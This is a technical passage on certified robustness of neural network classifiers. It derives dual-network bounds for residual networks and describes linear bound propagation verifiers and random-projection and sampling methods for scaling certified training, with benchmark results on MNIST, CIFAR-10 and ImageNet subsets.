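Wong and Kolter's derivation assumes that linear layers and ReLUs alternate and that each layer takes its input only from the one before. Many image classifiers are instead residual networks, in which a skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to its output. Wong and colleagues reduced the computation the bound requires and also rederived it to cover skip connections and activations other than the ReLU. The new derivation handles one operation at a time, much like the verifiers that now cover almost any architecture.

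### Networks with skip connections

The derivation starts from a network in which each layer is a sum of functions of all earlier layers:

$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} f_{ij}(z_j), \qquad i = 2, \dots, k$$

Here $z_1$ is the image and $z_k$ contains the logits. A linear map and the ReLU after it now count as separate layers. Most of the functions are zero. In a plain network, only the functions $f_{i,i-1}$ are nonzero, and a skip connection adds an identity function from an earlier layer. The aim is still to find a lower bound on the margin $c^\top z_k$ over all images in the ball.

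The main tool is the Fenchel conjugate of a function $f$:

$$f^*(y) = \max_x \; x^\top y - f(x)$$

It follows that $f(x) \ge x^\top y - f^*(y)$ for every $x$ and $y$, whether or not $f$ is convex. Each $y$ therefore gives a linear lower bound on $f$ with slope $y$, and $f^*(y)$ is how far the line $x^\top y$ must be lowered to stay below $f$ everywhere.

To apply this to a network, let the indicator $\chi_i$ be 0 if the equation for layer $i$ holds and infinite otherwise. Adding the indicators to the margin does not change its minimum. In a plain network, each indicator involves two neighbouring layers, and we can replace it with the linear bound from its conjugate. Every layer between the image and the logits is the output of one equation and the input of the next, so the terms for that layer cancel if their slopes match.

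A skip connection makes one layer an input to several equations. Conjugating each equation separately would then maximise over that layer once per equation, as if it could take a different value in each. Wong and colleagues avoid this by grouping the terms by the layer they come from instead of the layer they feed. For each layer $i$ they define

$$\chi_i^*(-\nu_i, \nu_{i+1}, \dots, \nu_k) = \max_{z_i} \Big[ -\nu_i^\top z_i + \sum_{j>i} \nu_j^\top f_{ji}(z_i) \Big]$$

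which covers everything that $z_i$ feeds into and maximises over $z_i$ only once. Their lemma is that, for any vectors $\nu_1, \dots, \nu_k$,

$$\sum_{i=2}^{k} \chi_i \;\ge\; \nu_k^\top z_k - \nu_1^\top z_1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \chi_i^*(-\nu_i, \nu_{i+1}, \dots, \nu_k)$$

The proof is short. If any equation fails, the left side is infinite and there is nothing to show. If they all hold, the left side is zero, and so is any weighted sum of the differences between the two sides of each equation:

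$$0 = \sum_{i=2}^{k} \nu_i^\top \Big( z_i - \sum_{j<i} f_{ij}(z_j) \Big) = \nu_k^\top z_k - \nu_1^\top z_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \Big[ \nu_i^\top z_i - \sum_{j>i} \nu_j^\top f_{ji}(z_i) \Big]$$

The second step only adds and subtracts $\nu_1^\top z_1$ and rearranges the terms. Each square bracket then contains a single layer $z_i$, and the smallest possible value of the bracket is $-\chi_i^*$.

The bound on the margin follows by setting $\nu_k = -c$. The lemma then gives $c^\top z_k \ge -\nu_1^\top z_1 - \sum_i \chi_i^*$, and over the ball the first term is at least $-\nu_1^\top x - \epsilon\|\nu_1\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm (the l1 norm for l-infinity perturbations). The conjugates may be hard to compute, but any upper bounds on them will do. Suppose that functions $g_{ij}$ and $h_i$ satisfy

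$$\chi_i^*(-\nu_i, \nu_{i+1}, \dots, \nu_k) \le h_i(\nu_i, \dots, \nu_k) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \nu_i = \sum_{j>i} g_{ij}(\nu_j)$$

Theorem 1 of the paper states that the margin is then at least

$$J = -\nu_1^\top x - \epsilon\|\nu_1\|_* - \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} h_i(\nu_i, \dots, \nu_k)$$

The functions $g_{ij}$ form the dual network, which starts from $-c$ at the logits and runs backward to the image. The $h_i$ are penalty terms that accumulate during this backward pass.

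### Four dual layers

Wong and colleagues call such a bound on a conjugate function a dual layer. It consists of a backward rule $g$ and a penalty term $h$ for one operation.

For a linear map $Wz + b$, the expression to maximise is $z^\top(W^\top\nu_{i+1} - \nu_i) + b^\top\nu_{i+1}$. It is unbounded unless $\nu_i = W^\top\nu_{i+1}$, which is therefore the backward rule. The maximum is then $b^\top\nu_{i+1}$, and this dual layer is exact.

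For a ReLU we can restrict the maximum to inputs between $l$ and $u$, because no image in the ball produces any others. Stable units follow the same rules as in the 2017 dual network and cost nothing. For an unstable unit, the quantity $-z\nu_i + \max(0,z)\,\nu_{i+1}$ is largest at $z = l$, $z = 0$ or $z = u$. These are the corners of the triangle from the 2017 relaxation, so the conjugate leads back to the same triangle. The backward rule

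$$\nu_i = \frac{u}{u-l}\,\nu_{i+1}$$

makes the values at $l$ and $u$ equal. Both are then $-l\,\nu_i$, while the value at 0 is 0, and the cost is $-l\,[\nu_i]_+$. With only linear maps and ReLUs, $J$ is therefore exactly Wong and Kolter's bound.

A residual block shows what the new derivation adds. Take an input $z_1$ that passes through a linear map, a ReLU and a second linear map before the skip connection adds $z_1$ back:

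$$z_2 = W_1 z_1 + b_1, \qquad z_3 = \max(0, z_2), \qquad z_4 = W_3 z_3 + b_3 + z_1$$

The dual block runs in the opposite direction:

$$\nu_3 = W_3^\top \nu_4, \qquad \nu_2 = D_2\,\nu_3, \qquad \nu_1 = W_1^\top \nu_2 + \nu_4$$

where $D_2$ is the diagonal matrix of ReLU slopes. The skip connection now carries $\nu_4$ directly to the start of the block and adds it to the dual variable there. The reason is that $z_1$ feeds both $z_2$ and $z_4$, so the quantity to maximise over $z_1$ contains $\nu_2^\top W_1 z_1$ and $\nu_4^\top z_1$, and $\nu_1$ must cancel both. The skip adds no cost and no looseness of its own.

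The addition matters because contributions from the two routes can cancel before the norm is taken. Suppose the image is a single pixel with value 0, the radius is 1, and the margin is $0.75 + x + \max(0, -x)$. The true worst margin is 0.75, since the ReLU offsets any negative $x$. In the dual network $\nu_4 = -1$, the ReLU's slope is 1/2, and $\nu_1 = 1/2 - 1 = -1/2$. The bound is $0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$, which is positive and so certifies the input. Bounding the two routes separately by intervals gives $0.75 - 1 + 0 = -0.25$, which is too low to certify it.

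Hardtanh, which clips its input to the range from −1 to 1, needs more cases because it has two kinks:

| Input range | Backward rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| $u \le -1$ | $\nu_i = 0$ | $-\nu_{i+1}$ |
| $l \ge 1$ | $\nu_i = 0$ | $\nu_{i+1}$ |
| $-1 \le l$ and $u \le 1$ | $\nu_i = \nu_{i+1}$ | $0$ |
| $l < -1 < u \le 1$ | $\nu_i = \frac{1+u}{u-l}\,\nu_{i+1}$ | $\max(-l\,\nu_i,\ \nu_i) - \nu_{i+1}$ |
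| $-1 \le l < 1 < u$ | $\nu_i = \frac{1-l}{u-l}\,\nu_{i+1}$ | $\max(-\nu_i,\ -u\,\nu_i) + \nu_{i+1}$ |
| $l < -1$ and $u > 1$, with $u = -l$ | $\nu_i = \frac{2}{1+u}\,\nu_{i+1}$ | $\frac{u-1}{u+1}\,\lvert\nu_{i+1}\rvert$ |

When the range crosses one kink, the relaxation is a triangle, as for the ReLU. When it crosses both, the relaxation is a quadrilateral whose two sloping edges have slopes $2/(1-l)$ and $2/(1+u)$. These slopes are equal only if $u = -l$. Otherwise, the backward rule can match the slope of at most one edge, and the penalty is the largest value at the four corners.

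### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales each unit by the mean and variance of its values across the current batch, then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. During training the output for one image therefore depends on the other images in the batch, which the derivation does not allow. At test time the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ are fixed, and the operation is linear:

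$$z \;\mapsto\; \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau}}\,z + \Big(\beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau}}\Big)$$

with $\tau$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. The linear dual layer then applies without any loss. *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) likewise counts batch normalisation as an affine layer once its parameters are fixed. In training, Wong and colleagues simply used the statistics of the current batch as a heuristic, which leaves certificates computed later with fixed statistics sound.

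They found that batch normalisation may help training converge but makes the bound worse. It tends to centre the inputs of the next ReLUs near zero, so more of those ReLUs are unstable. It also puts the kink near the middle of each range, which makes the triangles taller.

### AutoDual

Automatic differentiation combines the derivatives of elementary operations by the chain rule, so nobody has to derive the gradient of a whole network by hand. AutoDual, the algorithm that Wong and colleagues built on Theorem 1, does the same with dual layers. A derivative depends only on the current input, while the dual layer of a ReLU depends on the bounds $l$ and $u$, which hold over the entire ball. AutoDual therefore has to bound each layer before it can construct the next dual layer.

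Finding these limits could require a new backward pass from every layer. AutoDual avoids that if all the backward rules are linear. Let $G_{mi}$ be the matrix of the rule $g_{mi}$, and $N_{ji}$ the matrix that carries a dual vector from layer $i$ all the way back to layer $j$. Then $N_{jj}$ is the identity and

$$N_{ji} = \sum_{m=j}^{i-1} N_{jm}\, G_{mi}$$

The matrices $N_{jm}$ are already available from earlier layers, so one pass from the image to the logits builds the entire dual network. A skip connection adds one term to the sum. If a rule used different slopes for positive and negative dual variables, no fixed matrix could represent it, and the stored products could not be used.

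As in the 2017 method, linearity also lets one dual vector give both limits for a hidden unit. The algorithm computes these limits only where a nonlinear operation requires them. The largest residual network that Wong and colleagues trained had 107,496 hidden units, more than 20 times as many as the 2017 MNIST network, although a network of that size also required random projections.

### Conjugates for smooth activations and max pooling

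For other activations, Wong and colleagues referred readers to formulas from a group at DeepMind. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, attach multipliers to every equation in a layered network. What remains is a separate problem for each unit with activation $\sigma$:

$$\max_{l \le y \le u} \; \mu y - \lambda\,\sigma(y)$$

The maximum lies at an endpoint or where the derivative is zero. For the sigmoid, the derivative vanishes where $\sigma(y)(1-\sigma(y)) = \mu/\lambda$, which has solutions only if $\mu/\lambda$ is positive and at most 1/4:

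$$y = \log\frac{t}{1-t}, \qquad t = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 4\mu/\lambda}}{2}$$

For tanh the candidates are $y = \pm\operatorname{arctanh}\sqrt{1-\mu/\lambda}$. Max pooling outputs the largest of several inputs, so the method assumes in turn that each input is the largest, optimises the others, and solves the remaining one-dimensional problem. For any other activation, one can cut the range into pieces and bound the two terms separately on each, with pieces short enough to bring the bound as close to the true maximum as desired.

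These formulas give the objective value for any choice of dual variables, but a dual layer also needs a backward rule to choose them. Dvijotham and colleagues use a subgradient method to search for the best dual variables separately for each image. Stopping the search at any time still gives a valid bound, and for ReLU networks the search's optimum equals that of the linear program behind Wong and Kolter's bound. This method suits verifying a finished network better than training, where a single backward pass per class takes much less computation. *CAPM* (2024) later extended the dual network to convolutional networks with max pooling.

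### The same bounds without duality

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) derived the same bounds more directly. Its algorithm, Fast-Lin, encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines of slope $u/(u-l)$, one through the origin and one along the top of the triangle. Starting from an output, it substitutes these lines for the ReLUs, layer by layer, until only a linear function of the image is left, which is easy to minimise over a norm ball. The coefficients from this substitution are, up to sign, the dual variables, and the paper notes that its procedure for the hidden units coincides with Wong and Kolter's.

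This way of deriving the bound, linear bound propagation, is easier to extend than the dual derivation because a new activation needs only one line above it and one below. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presented CROWN, which lets the two lines have different slopes. Sigmoid and tanh are convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones. If the input range is entirely positive, the lower line joins the curve's two endpoints and the upper line is a tangent. If it is entirely negative, these roles are swapped. If it includes zero, each line passes through one endpoint and is tangent to the curve on the other side of zero.

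For an unstable ReLU, CROWN keeps the upper line but gives the lower line slope 1 if $u \ge |l|$ and slope 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. In the one-pixel example above, $u = |l| = 1$, so the slope is 1 and the lower bound becomes $0.75 + x - x = 0.75$, the exact answer. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 units, Zhang and colleagues found that the average certified l-infinity radius rose by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, which is still less than half of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. The computation took just under twice as long.

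The line CROWN uses at each unit depends on the sign of the coefficient there. Because the lines have different slopes, the backward rule is no longer linear, and upper and lower bounds need separate passes. CROWN also cannot reuse earlier products as AutoDual does.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that Fast-Lin, Wong and Kolter's usual bound, and CROWN are the same greedy algorithm with different lower slopes. A slope of $u/(u-l)$ gives the first two, and an adaptive slope gives CROWN. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, varied how far back the substitution runs. No substitution gives interval bound propagation, substitution from the last layer only gives the bound used in CROWN-IBP training, and substitution from every layer gives Fast-Lin or CROWN.

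### Bounds for any computational graph

Until 2020, each new architecture still required its own derivation and code. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) replaced these with auto_LiRPA, a library that computes linear bounds for an ordinary PyTorch model. The library treats the model as a graph of operations. It starts with a coefficient of 1 at the output, replaces each operation with linear bounds in terms of its inputs, and passes the coefficients back. If an operation feeds several others, the library adds up the coefficients from all of them before continuing backward, which extends the rule for residual blocks to arbitrary graphs.

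Most networks can be built from affine maps, nonlinear functions of one variable, and nonlinear functions of two variables, such as multiplication. The four dual layers above do not cover the last kind, because a product of two quantities that both depend on the input is not a sum of functions of each. Transformers use such two-variable functions, and bounding the effect of changing the weights also requires them.

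The loss can also be part of the graph. Wong and Kolter's method needs a margin bound for each wrong class, which takes a lot of computation when there are hundreds of classes. Xu and colleagues bound the sum of exponentials inside the cross-entropy directly, with one backward pass instead of one per class. With intervals for the hidden units, training took about three to five times as long as ordinary training. This made it possible to train on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and on a 64×64-pixel version of ImageNet, which has 1,000. On the latter, certified accuracy at radius 1/255 was only 8.73%.

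More complex architectures gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, a plain convolutional network with batch normalisation reached 33.38% certified accuracy, slightly more than any of the three larger designs with skip or dense connections. On Tiny ImageNet at radius 1/255, a wide residual network reached 15.86% certified accuracy, compared with 12.69% for the plain network.

### Attention and the verifiers of 2026

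α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual verification competition in 2026, builds directly on this work and computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it supports convolutions, pooling, residual connections, recurrent networks and Transformers, and nonlinearities from the ReLU to trigonometric functions. The α stands for the slopes, which Wong and Kolter fixed in advance and α,β-CROWN optimises by gradient ascent. The GenBaB extension adds branch and bound for general nonlinearities, whereas earlier versions could branch only on ReLUs.

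A method can support an operation and still bound it loosely. Attention, the central operation of a Transformer, computes a score for each pair of tokens as a dot product, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and uses these weights to average the tokens' values. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) identifies the products and the softmax as the reasons Transformers are harder to verify than earlier networks. Both factors of each product vary with the input, and every softmax output depends on all the scores.

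Xu and colleagues had some early success with small Transformers that classify the sentiment of a sentence. After ordinary training, the model had 82.0% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy was 65.0% when one word could be replaced by a synonym, but only 38.7% when six could. Certified training raised the last figure to 77.4% but lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points.

A more recent method treats part of the problem exactly. Suppose the verifier knows an interval for each score $s_j$ and needs the smallest value of a weighted average of the softmax outputs:

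$$\min_{l \le s \le u} \; \frac{\sum_j w_j e^{s_j}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If all scores but one are fixed, this ratio only rises or only falls as the remaining score increases, so the minimum has every score at an end of its interval. With $K$ tokens, that leaves $2^K$ combinations. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) proved in *Vertex-Softmax* that only $K+1$ of them need to be checked. At the minimum, the scores with the smallest weights $w_j$ are at their upper limits and the rest are at their lower limits, so it is enough to sort the weights and try every cut-off point.

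They also proved that no method can get a tighter bound from the score intervals alone. In terms of dual layers, the minimum is the exact conjugate of the softmax with the dual variable for the scores set to zero. Nothing then propagates back through the scores to the image, and the bound ignores that one pixel can change several scores together.

On small attention models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the method certified 77.8% of correctly classified images at radius 0.03, compared with 20.3% for CROWN. With all ten digits, it certified only 12.9% at radius 0.02, compared with 3.3% for CROWN. Both radii are well below the 0.1 at which Wong and Kolter had certified most MNIST test images in 2017, using a network trained for certification.

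## Random projections that make the cost linear, 2018

Extending the bound to residual networks does not make it cheaper. Two of its terms are responsible for the quadratic cost:

$$\epsilon\,\|\hat\nu_1\|_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{j\in\mathcal I_i} l_{i,j}\,[\nu_{i,j}]_+$$

The limits $l$ and $u$ of each hidden unit depend on that unit's values of two terms, the input norm and the ReLU sum. Computing these terms exactly requires passing one vector per pixel and one per unstable ReLU through the network for every image. Wong and colleagues instead passed a small fixed number of random vectors, usually 50, and estimated both terms from the results.

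### Estimating a norm from random numbers

The exact method builds the matrix $N = W_1^\top D_2 W_2^\top D_3 \cdots$, which has one row per pixel and one column per unit in the current layer. If $v$ is the column for some unit, computing the input norm requires only $\|v\|_1 = \sum_i |v_i|$, not the individual entries.

Draw independent numbers $z_i$ from the standard Cauchy distribution, which has density $1/(\pi(1+z^2))$ and tails so heavy that its mean does not exist. Its characteristic function is $E[e^{itz}] = e^{-|t|}$, so the weighted sum $X = \sum_i v_i z_i$ has

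$$E\big[e^{itX}\big] = \prod_i e^{-|v_i t|} = e^{-\|v\|_1 |t|}$$

This is the characteristic function of a Cauchy variable with scale $\|v\|_1$. In other words, $X$ has the same distribution as a single standard Cauchy number multiplied by the norm. Furthermore,

$$P(|X| \le s) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{s}{\|v\|_1}$$

which equals one half at $s = \|v\|_1$. The median of $|X|$ is therefore exactly the norm, and the sample median of $r$ independent projections estimates it. Averaging $|X|$ would not work, because its expected value is infinite.

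Li, Hastie and Church, in *Nonlinear Estimators and Tail Bounds for Dimension Reduction in l_1*, credit the median estimator to Indyk and work out its accuracy. For $r$ draws from a density with value $f$ at the median, the sample median has a standard deviation of about $1/(2f\sqrt r)$. Here $f = 1/(\pi\|v\|_1)$, so the relative standard error is

$$\frac{\pi}{2\sqrt r}$$

or 50% for 10 projections, 22% for 50 and 16% for 100. The estimate is also too high on average, by roughly $\pi^2/(8r)$, or 12% for 10 projections and 2.5% for 50. This bias is on the safe side, since a larger norm lowers the bound on the margin, but the random scatter is several times larger.

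The saving comes from the order of multiplication. Put $r$ rows of Cauchy numbers into a matrix $R$ and compute

$$RN = \big(\big(R\,W_1^\top\big)\,D_2\big)\,W_2^\top \cdots$$

from left to right. The algorithm never forms $N$, and a single $R$ serves every unit, because each column of $RN$ holds $r$ projections of one unit's vector. On MNIST, 10 or 50 rows replace the 784 rows of the identity matrix.

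The random projections work only if the backward rule is linear, so they can't be combined with CROWN's adaptive slopes. They require the fixed slope $u/(u-l)$, which gives somewhat looser bounds.

### The sum over unstable ReLUs

The ReLU sum keeps only positive entries, but $[a]_+ = (|a| + a)/2$, and $l_{i,j}$ is negative at every unstable unit. Hence

$$\sum_{j\in\mathcal I_i} l_{i,j}[\nu_{i,j}]_+ \;=\; -\frac12 \sum_{j\in\mathcal I_i} |l_{i,j}\nu_{i,j}| \;+\; \frac12\sum_{j\in\mathcal I_i} l_{i,j}\nu_{i,j}$$

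The sum of absolute values is another l1 norm. To estimate it, the algorithm draws Cauchy random numbers for the units of layer $i$, multiplies each by $l_{i,j}$, sets those at stable units to zero, and sends the result through the rest of the network. The remaining sum is linear, so one extra vector gives it exactly. In the two-pixel network from the 2017 method, both unstable units have $l = -2$ and $\nu = 1/2$. Each product is $-1$, so the norm is 2 and the sum is $-2$. The formula then gives $-1 - 1 = -2$, the correct value.

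The scaling above is the correct one, derived in the paper's appendix. The theorem in the main text instead has a factor $u/(u-l)$ at the stable units and zero at the unstable ones, which would discard every term of the sum.

### One pass through the layers

The complete procedure alternates between estimating limits and using them:

1. Draw $R$ for the image and multiply it by the first layer's weights. The column medians estimate the input norms, which give $l$ and $u$ for the first hidden layer. (The weights also give these limits exactly.)
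2. Use the limits to find the unstable ReLUs and build the diagonal matrix of slopes.
3. Draw new Cauchy numbers for this ReLU layer, scale them by $l$ as above, and add the single vector for the linear part.
4. Multiply all the vectors, old and new, by the slopes and by the next layer's weights.
5. Take the column medians again, combine them with the bias terms to get the next layer's limits, and return to step 2.

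For the last hidden layer of the small MNIST network, random projection uses 32 vectors per image with $r = 10$ and 152 with $r = 50$, plus a few for the biases, while the exact method uses about 900. The backward pass also needs less memory, because the gradient of a median flows only through the middle one or two entries of each column.

The amount of computation is linear in the number of units only if the depth is fixed. Each ReLU layer adds $r+1$ vectors that must be propagated through every later layer, so a deeper network needs more computation per unit.

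### Estimates in training, proofs in testing

A median can fall below the true norm, which makes the "bound" on the margin too high. In the two-pixel network, the exact bound is 0.5 and the true worst margin is 1.5. If the medians underestimated both norms by half, the calculation would give 1.5, and any larger underestimate would give a value above the true worst margin. With 10 projections, an underestimate by half is only one standard error.

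A wrong estimate during training can lead to worse weights, but it does not make the certificate unsound, because the certificate depends only on the final weights and the bound computed for them afterwards. Wong and colleagues therefore use the median only for training. At test time they compute the bound exactly, which fits in memory because there are no gradients to store.

If even that is too expensive, they propose a bound that holds with high probability. It uses the geometric mean of the projections,

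$$\hat d = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^r |X_i|\Big)^{1/r}$$

which works because the expected value of $\log|X|$ is exactly $\log\|v\|_1$. With many projections it is as accurate as the median, and with few it is more accurate. More usefully, Li and colleagues derived explicit tail bounds for it. The probability that it falls short of the norm by more than a fraction $\eta$ shrinks exponentially with $r$, so $\hat d/(1-\eta)$ is an upper bound on the norm with a known probability of failure.

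A certificate needs many such estimates to hold at once. In the small MNIST network, each of the 3,136 units in the first hidden layer needs one estimate, for its input norm. Each of the 1,568 units in the second layer needs two, because there is also a ReLU sum, and each of the 100 units in the third needs three, for a total of 6,572 estimates. For a total failure probability of 0.01, each estimate may fail with a probability of about 1.5 in a million.

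Wong and colleagues get there by repeating each estimate ten times with fresh random numbers and keeping the largest. All ten have to fail for the result to fail, so each one may fail with probability

$$\Big(\frac{0.01}{6572}\Big)^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

They achieve this with 200 projections and $\eta = 0.22$, which raises every estimate by 28% even before taking the maximum.

On MNIST this is only an illustration, because ten repeats of 200 projections use 2,000 random vectors, while 784 are enough to compute the input norm exactly. The failure probability also applies to each image separately, so up to 100 of the 10,000 test images on average could have an invalid bound, though an invalid bound does not always produce a false certificate. In addition, the tail bound assumes a vector fixed before the random numbers are drawn. If the algorithm carries one $R$ through all the layers, the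 later slopes already depend on $R$, and a strict guarantee would need new draws for each layer.

### Time and memory

To measure the scaling, Wong and colleagues timed a single 3×3 convolutional layer on MNIST-sized images and added filters to increase the number of hidden units. On one Titan X GPU, the exact method ran out of memory at around 50,000 units (52,800 in the figure's caption, 50,280 in the text). The projected method's time grew linearly up to 4,202,240 units, where it took 0.96 seconds.

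This benchmark covers a single layer, and the networks trained in the paper are much smaller. The largest, a 107,496-unit residual network for CIFAR-10, took 28 minutes per pass through the training data, or about 28 hours for all 60 passes. The large CIFAR-10 network has ten times as many units as the small one and took 466 seconds per pass instead of 48, which is almost exactly linear growth. The residual network has only 1.7 times as many units as the large one but took 3.6 times as long, so the number of units alone does not determine the training time.

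Small networks also benefit from random projections. With 10 projections, a pass through MNIST on the 2017 architecture took under a minute and used less than 700 MB of memory. Exact training had taken about three minutes per pass, on a different GPU, and used gigabytes of memory.

### Certified accuracy of single networks

The small network is the one from 2017. The large one has four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 512 units. Training used 50 projections in every row except the one marked "exact". The published error rates are in brackets.

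| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small, exact | 98.74% (1.26%) | 95.52% (4.48%) |
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 98.63% (1.37%) | 95.01% (4.99%) |
| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 98.92% (1.08%) | 96.33% (3.67%) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 85.13% (14.87%) | 56.90% (43.10%) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | large | 87.39% (12.61%) | 54.34% (45.66%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 61.09% (38.91%) | 47.25% (52.75%) |
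| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 68.72% (31.28%) | 53.41% (46.59%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | residual | 68.28% (31.72%) | 53.89% (46.11%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 27.76% (72.24%) | 20.75% (79.25%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | large | 19.44% (80.56%) | 16.57% (83.43%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | residual | 28.67% (71.33%) | 21.78% (78.22%) |

On the small MNIST network, estimating the bound instead of computing it lowered certified accuracy by half a point. That is a small loss for estimates with a standard error of 22%, though not quite the "no degradation in performance" that the paper describes. Wong and colleagues also found that 10 projections gave a test error comparable to exact training. They suggest that the noise acts as a regulariser, since the gap between training and test error shrank.

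The same two rows show that some of the progress since 2017 did not come from projections. With exact training, this network's certified accuracy rose from 94.18% in 2017 to 95.52% in 2018. The training schedule had also changed. The radius now started at 0.01 and reached 0.1 after 20 passes, and the learning rate then halved every 10 passes.

The projections made it possible to train larger networks, which had higher certified accuracy at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the residual network reached 53.89%, compared with 47.25% for the small network and 20% for the best earlier certified result, from Dvijotham and colleagues. On MNIST at 0.1, Wong and colleagues varied the width of a network with two convolutional layers. Certified accuracy rose from 93.49% (6.51%) at the smallest width to 95.21% (4.79%) at eight times that width, then fell to 94.73% (5.27%) at sixteen times, which they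 attributed to overfitting. It also rose with depth across the three depths they tried.

Extra capacity helped little at larger radii. The large network had lower certified accuracy than the small one on MNIST at 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The residual network trained at 8/255 classified only 28.67% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, when guessing would get 10%. Adversarial training had kept 45.8% accuracy under attack at that radius. Wong and colleagues attribute the problem to the bound, whose penalty on the weights leaves part of the network unused. Faster computation cannot fix that, and they turned to cascades of several networks instead.

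The method did not scale to ImageNet. In a footnote, Wong and colleagues acknowledge the irony of a paper about scaling that stops at CIFAR-10, but point out that their networks were more than ten times larger than any in earlier work on certified robustness. In a doctoral thesis, Wong (2020) still described ImageNet as beyond the method.

### Gaussian projections for l2 perturbations

If the perturbation has bounded l2 norm, the dual norm is also l2, and the bound contains $\epsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_2$. Gaussian numbers then take the place of Cauchy ones. For independent standard normal $z_i$, the projection $X = \sum_i v_i z_i$ is normal with variance $\|v\|_2^2$, so

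$$\|v\|_2^2 \;\approx\; \frac1r \sum_{i=1}^r X_i^2$$

This estimate is unbiased. The relative standard error of the norm is about $1/\sqrt{2r}$, or 10% for 50 projections. A Cauchy estimate would need almost five times as many projections to match it. The ReLU sum does not change with the perturbation norm, so it still contains an l1 norm that requires Cauchy numbers to estimate.

Wong and colleagues chose l2 radii that give a ball of roughly the same volume as the l-infinity ball, using $\epsilon_2 = \sqrt{d/\pi}\,\epsilon_\infty$, where $d$ is the input dimension. On MNIST, an l-infinity radius of 0.1 becomes an l2 radius of 1.58, about half the smallest distance between any two digits in the dataset. On CIFAR-10, 2/255 becomes 36/255, which matches the formula only if $d$ is the number of pixels (1,024) rather than colour values (3,072).

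Projections did not reduce certified accuracy on the small MNIST network, which reached 43.52% with exact training and 43.68% with projections. Its clean accuracy was about a point lower with projections. On CIFAR-10, the residual network reached 51.96% certified accuracy and 61.20% clean accuracy.

### Bounding fewer images

Another way to save computation is to bound only some of the training images. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *MixTrain*, do this by picking $k$ random images from each batch of 50 and computing a sound bound for those alone. The rest of the batch contributes only its ordinary loss:

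$$(1-\alpha)\, \underset{\text{whole batch}}{\text{mean}}\; L\big(f(x),y\big) \;+\; \alpha\, \underset{k \text{ images}}{\text{mean}}\; L\big(d_\epsilon(x),y\big)$$

where $d_\epsilon(x)$ stands for the worst-case outputs. The weight $\alpha$ changes during training. It rises by 0.05 after each pass in which accuracy exceeds a chosen target and falls by 0.05 otherwise. On the small CIFAR-10 network with $k = 1$, adjusting $\alpha$ in this way gave 37.6% certified accuracy, compared with 30.9% for a fixed value of 0.5, at about the same clean accuracy.

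Bounding fewer images does cost certified accuracy. With the small CIFAR-10 network, again over 60 passes:

| Images bounded per batch of 50 | Training time | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 71.1% | 37.6% |
| 5 | 45 minutes | 70.7% | 39.9% |
| 10 | 1 hour 18 minutes | 69.7% | 43.2% |
| 20 | 2 hours 42 minutes | 70.7% | 45.4% |

Wang and colleagues also compared MixTrain with the projection method, using 50 projections and giving each method 12 hours on the same type of GPU. On the large CIFAR-10 network, at a radius of 0.0348 after normalisation (2/255 in the original pixel values), MixTrain reached 74.1% clean and 50.2% certified accuracy, against 61.9% and 49.4% for projections. They write that MixTrain had higher certified accuracy on every network, but their results contain one exception, the large MNIST network at radius 0.1, where MixTrain certified 95.2% and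 the projection method 96.4%.

The comparison probably understates what projections can do. Wong and colleagues had reported 53.41% certified accuracy for the same large CIFAR-10 design, at 466 seconds per pass. In Wang and colleagues' runs, a pass took more than four times as long, so 12 hours covered only about 20 of the usual 60 passes. MixTrain reached its certified accuracy 15 times faster on average, but that average depends heavily on MNIST networks for which the projection method had not reached the target after 24 hours. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, MixTrain was about three times faster.

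MixTrain's clearest advantage is in clean accuracy, which was 7 to 13 points higher on CIFAR-10. The ordinary loss in its objective may explain more of this gain than the sampling does. The comparison with the projection method does not separate the effects of the two, and MixTrain also computes its bounds differently.

Wang and colleagues went beyond CIFAR-10 to a 200-class subset of ImageNet, using 64×64-pixel images and a residual network with 172,544 hidden units. After 12 hours, MixTrain had 26.2% clean and 19.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.4% and 5.1% for the projection method. Ordinary training reached only 36.2% clean accuracy on this network. MixTrain processed over eight times as many batches in those 12 hours, so the projection method was still early in its training. The stated radius is 0.007. If that refers to normalised values, as the CIFAR-10 radius does, it is less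 than half of one step on the 255-step brightness scale.

The two savings are compatible, since projections reduce the number of vectors per image and MixTrain reduces the number of images that need them.

### Later methods that kept the projections

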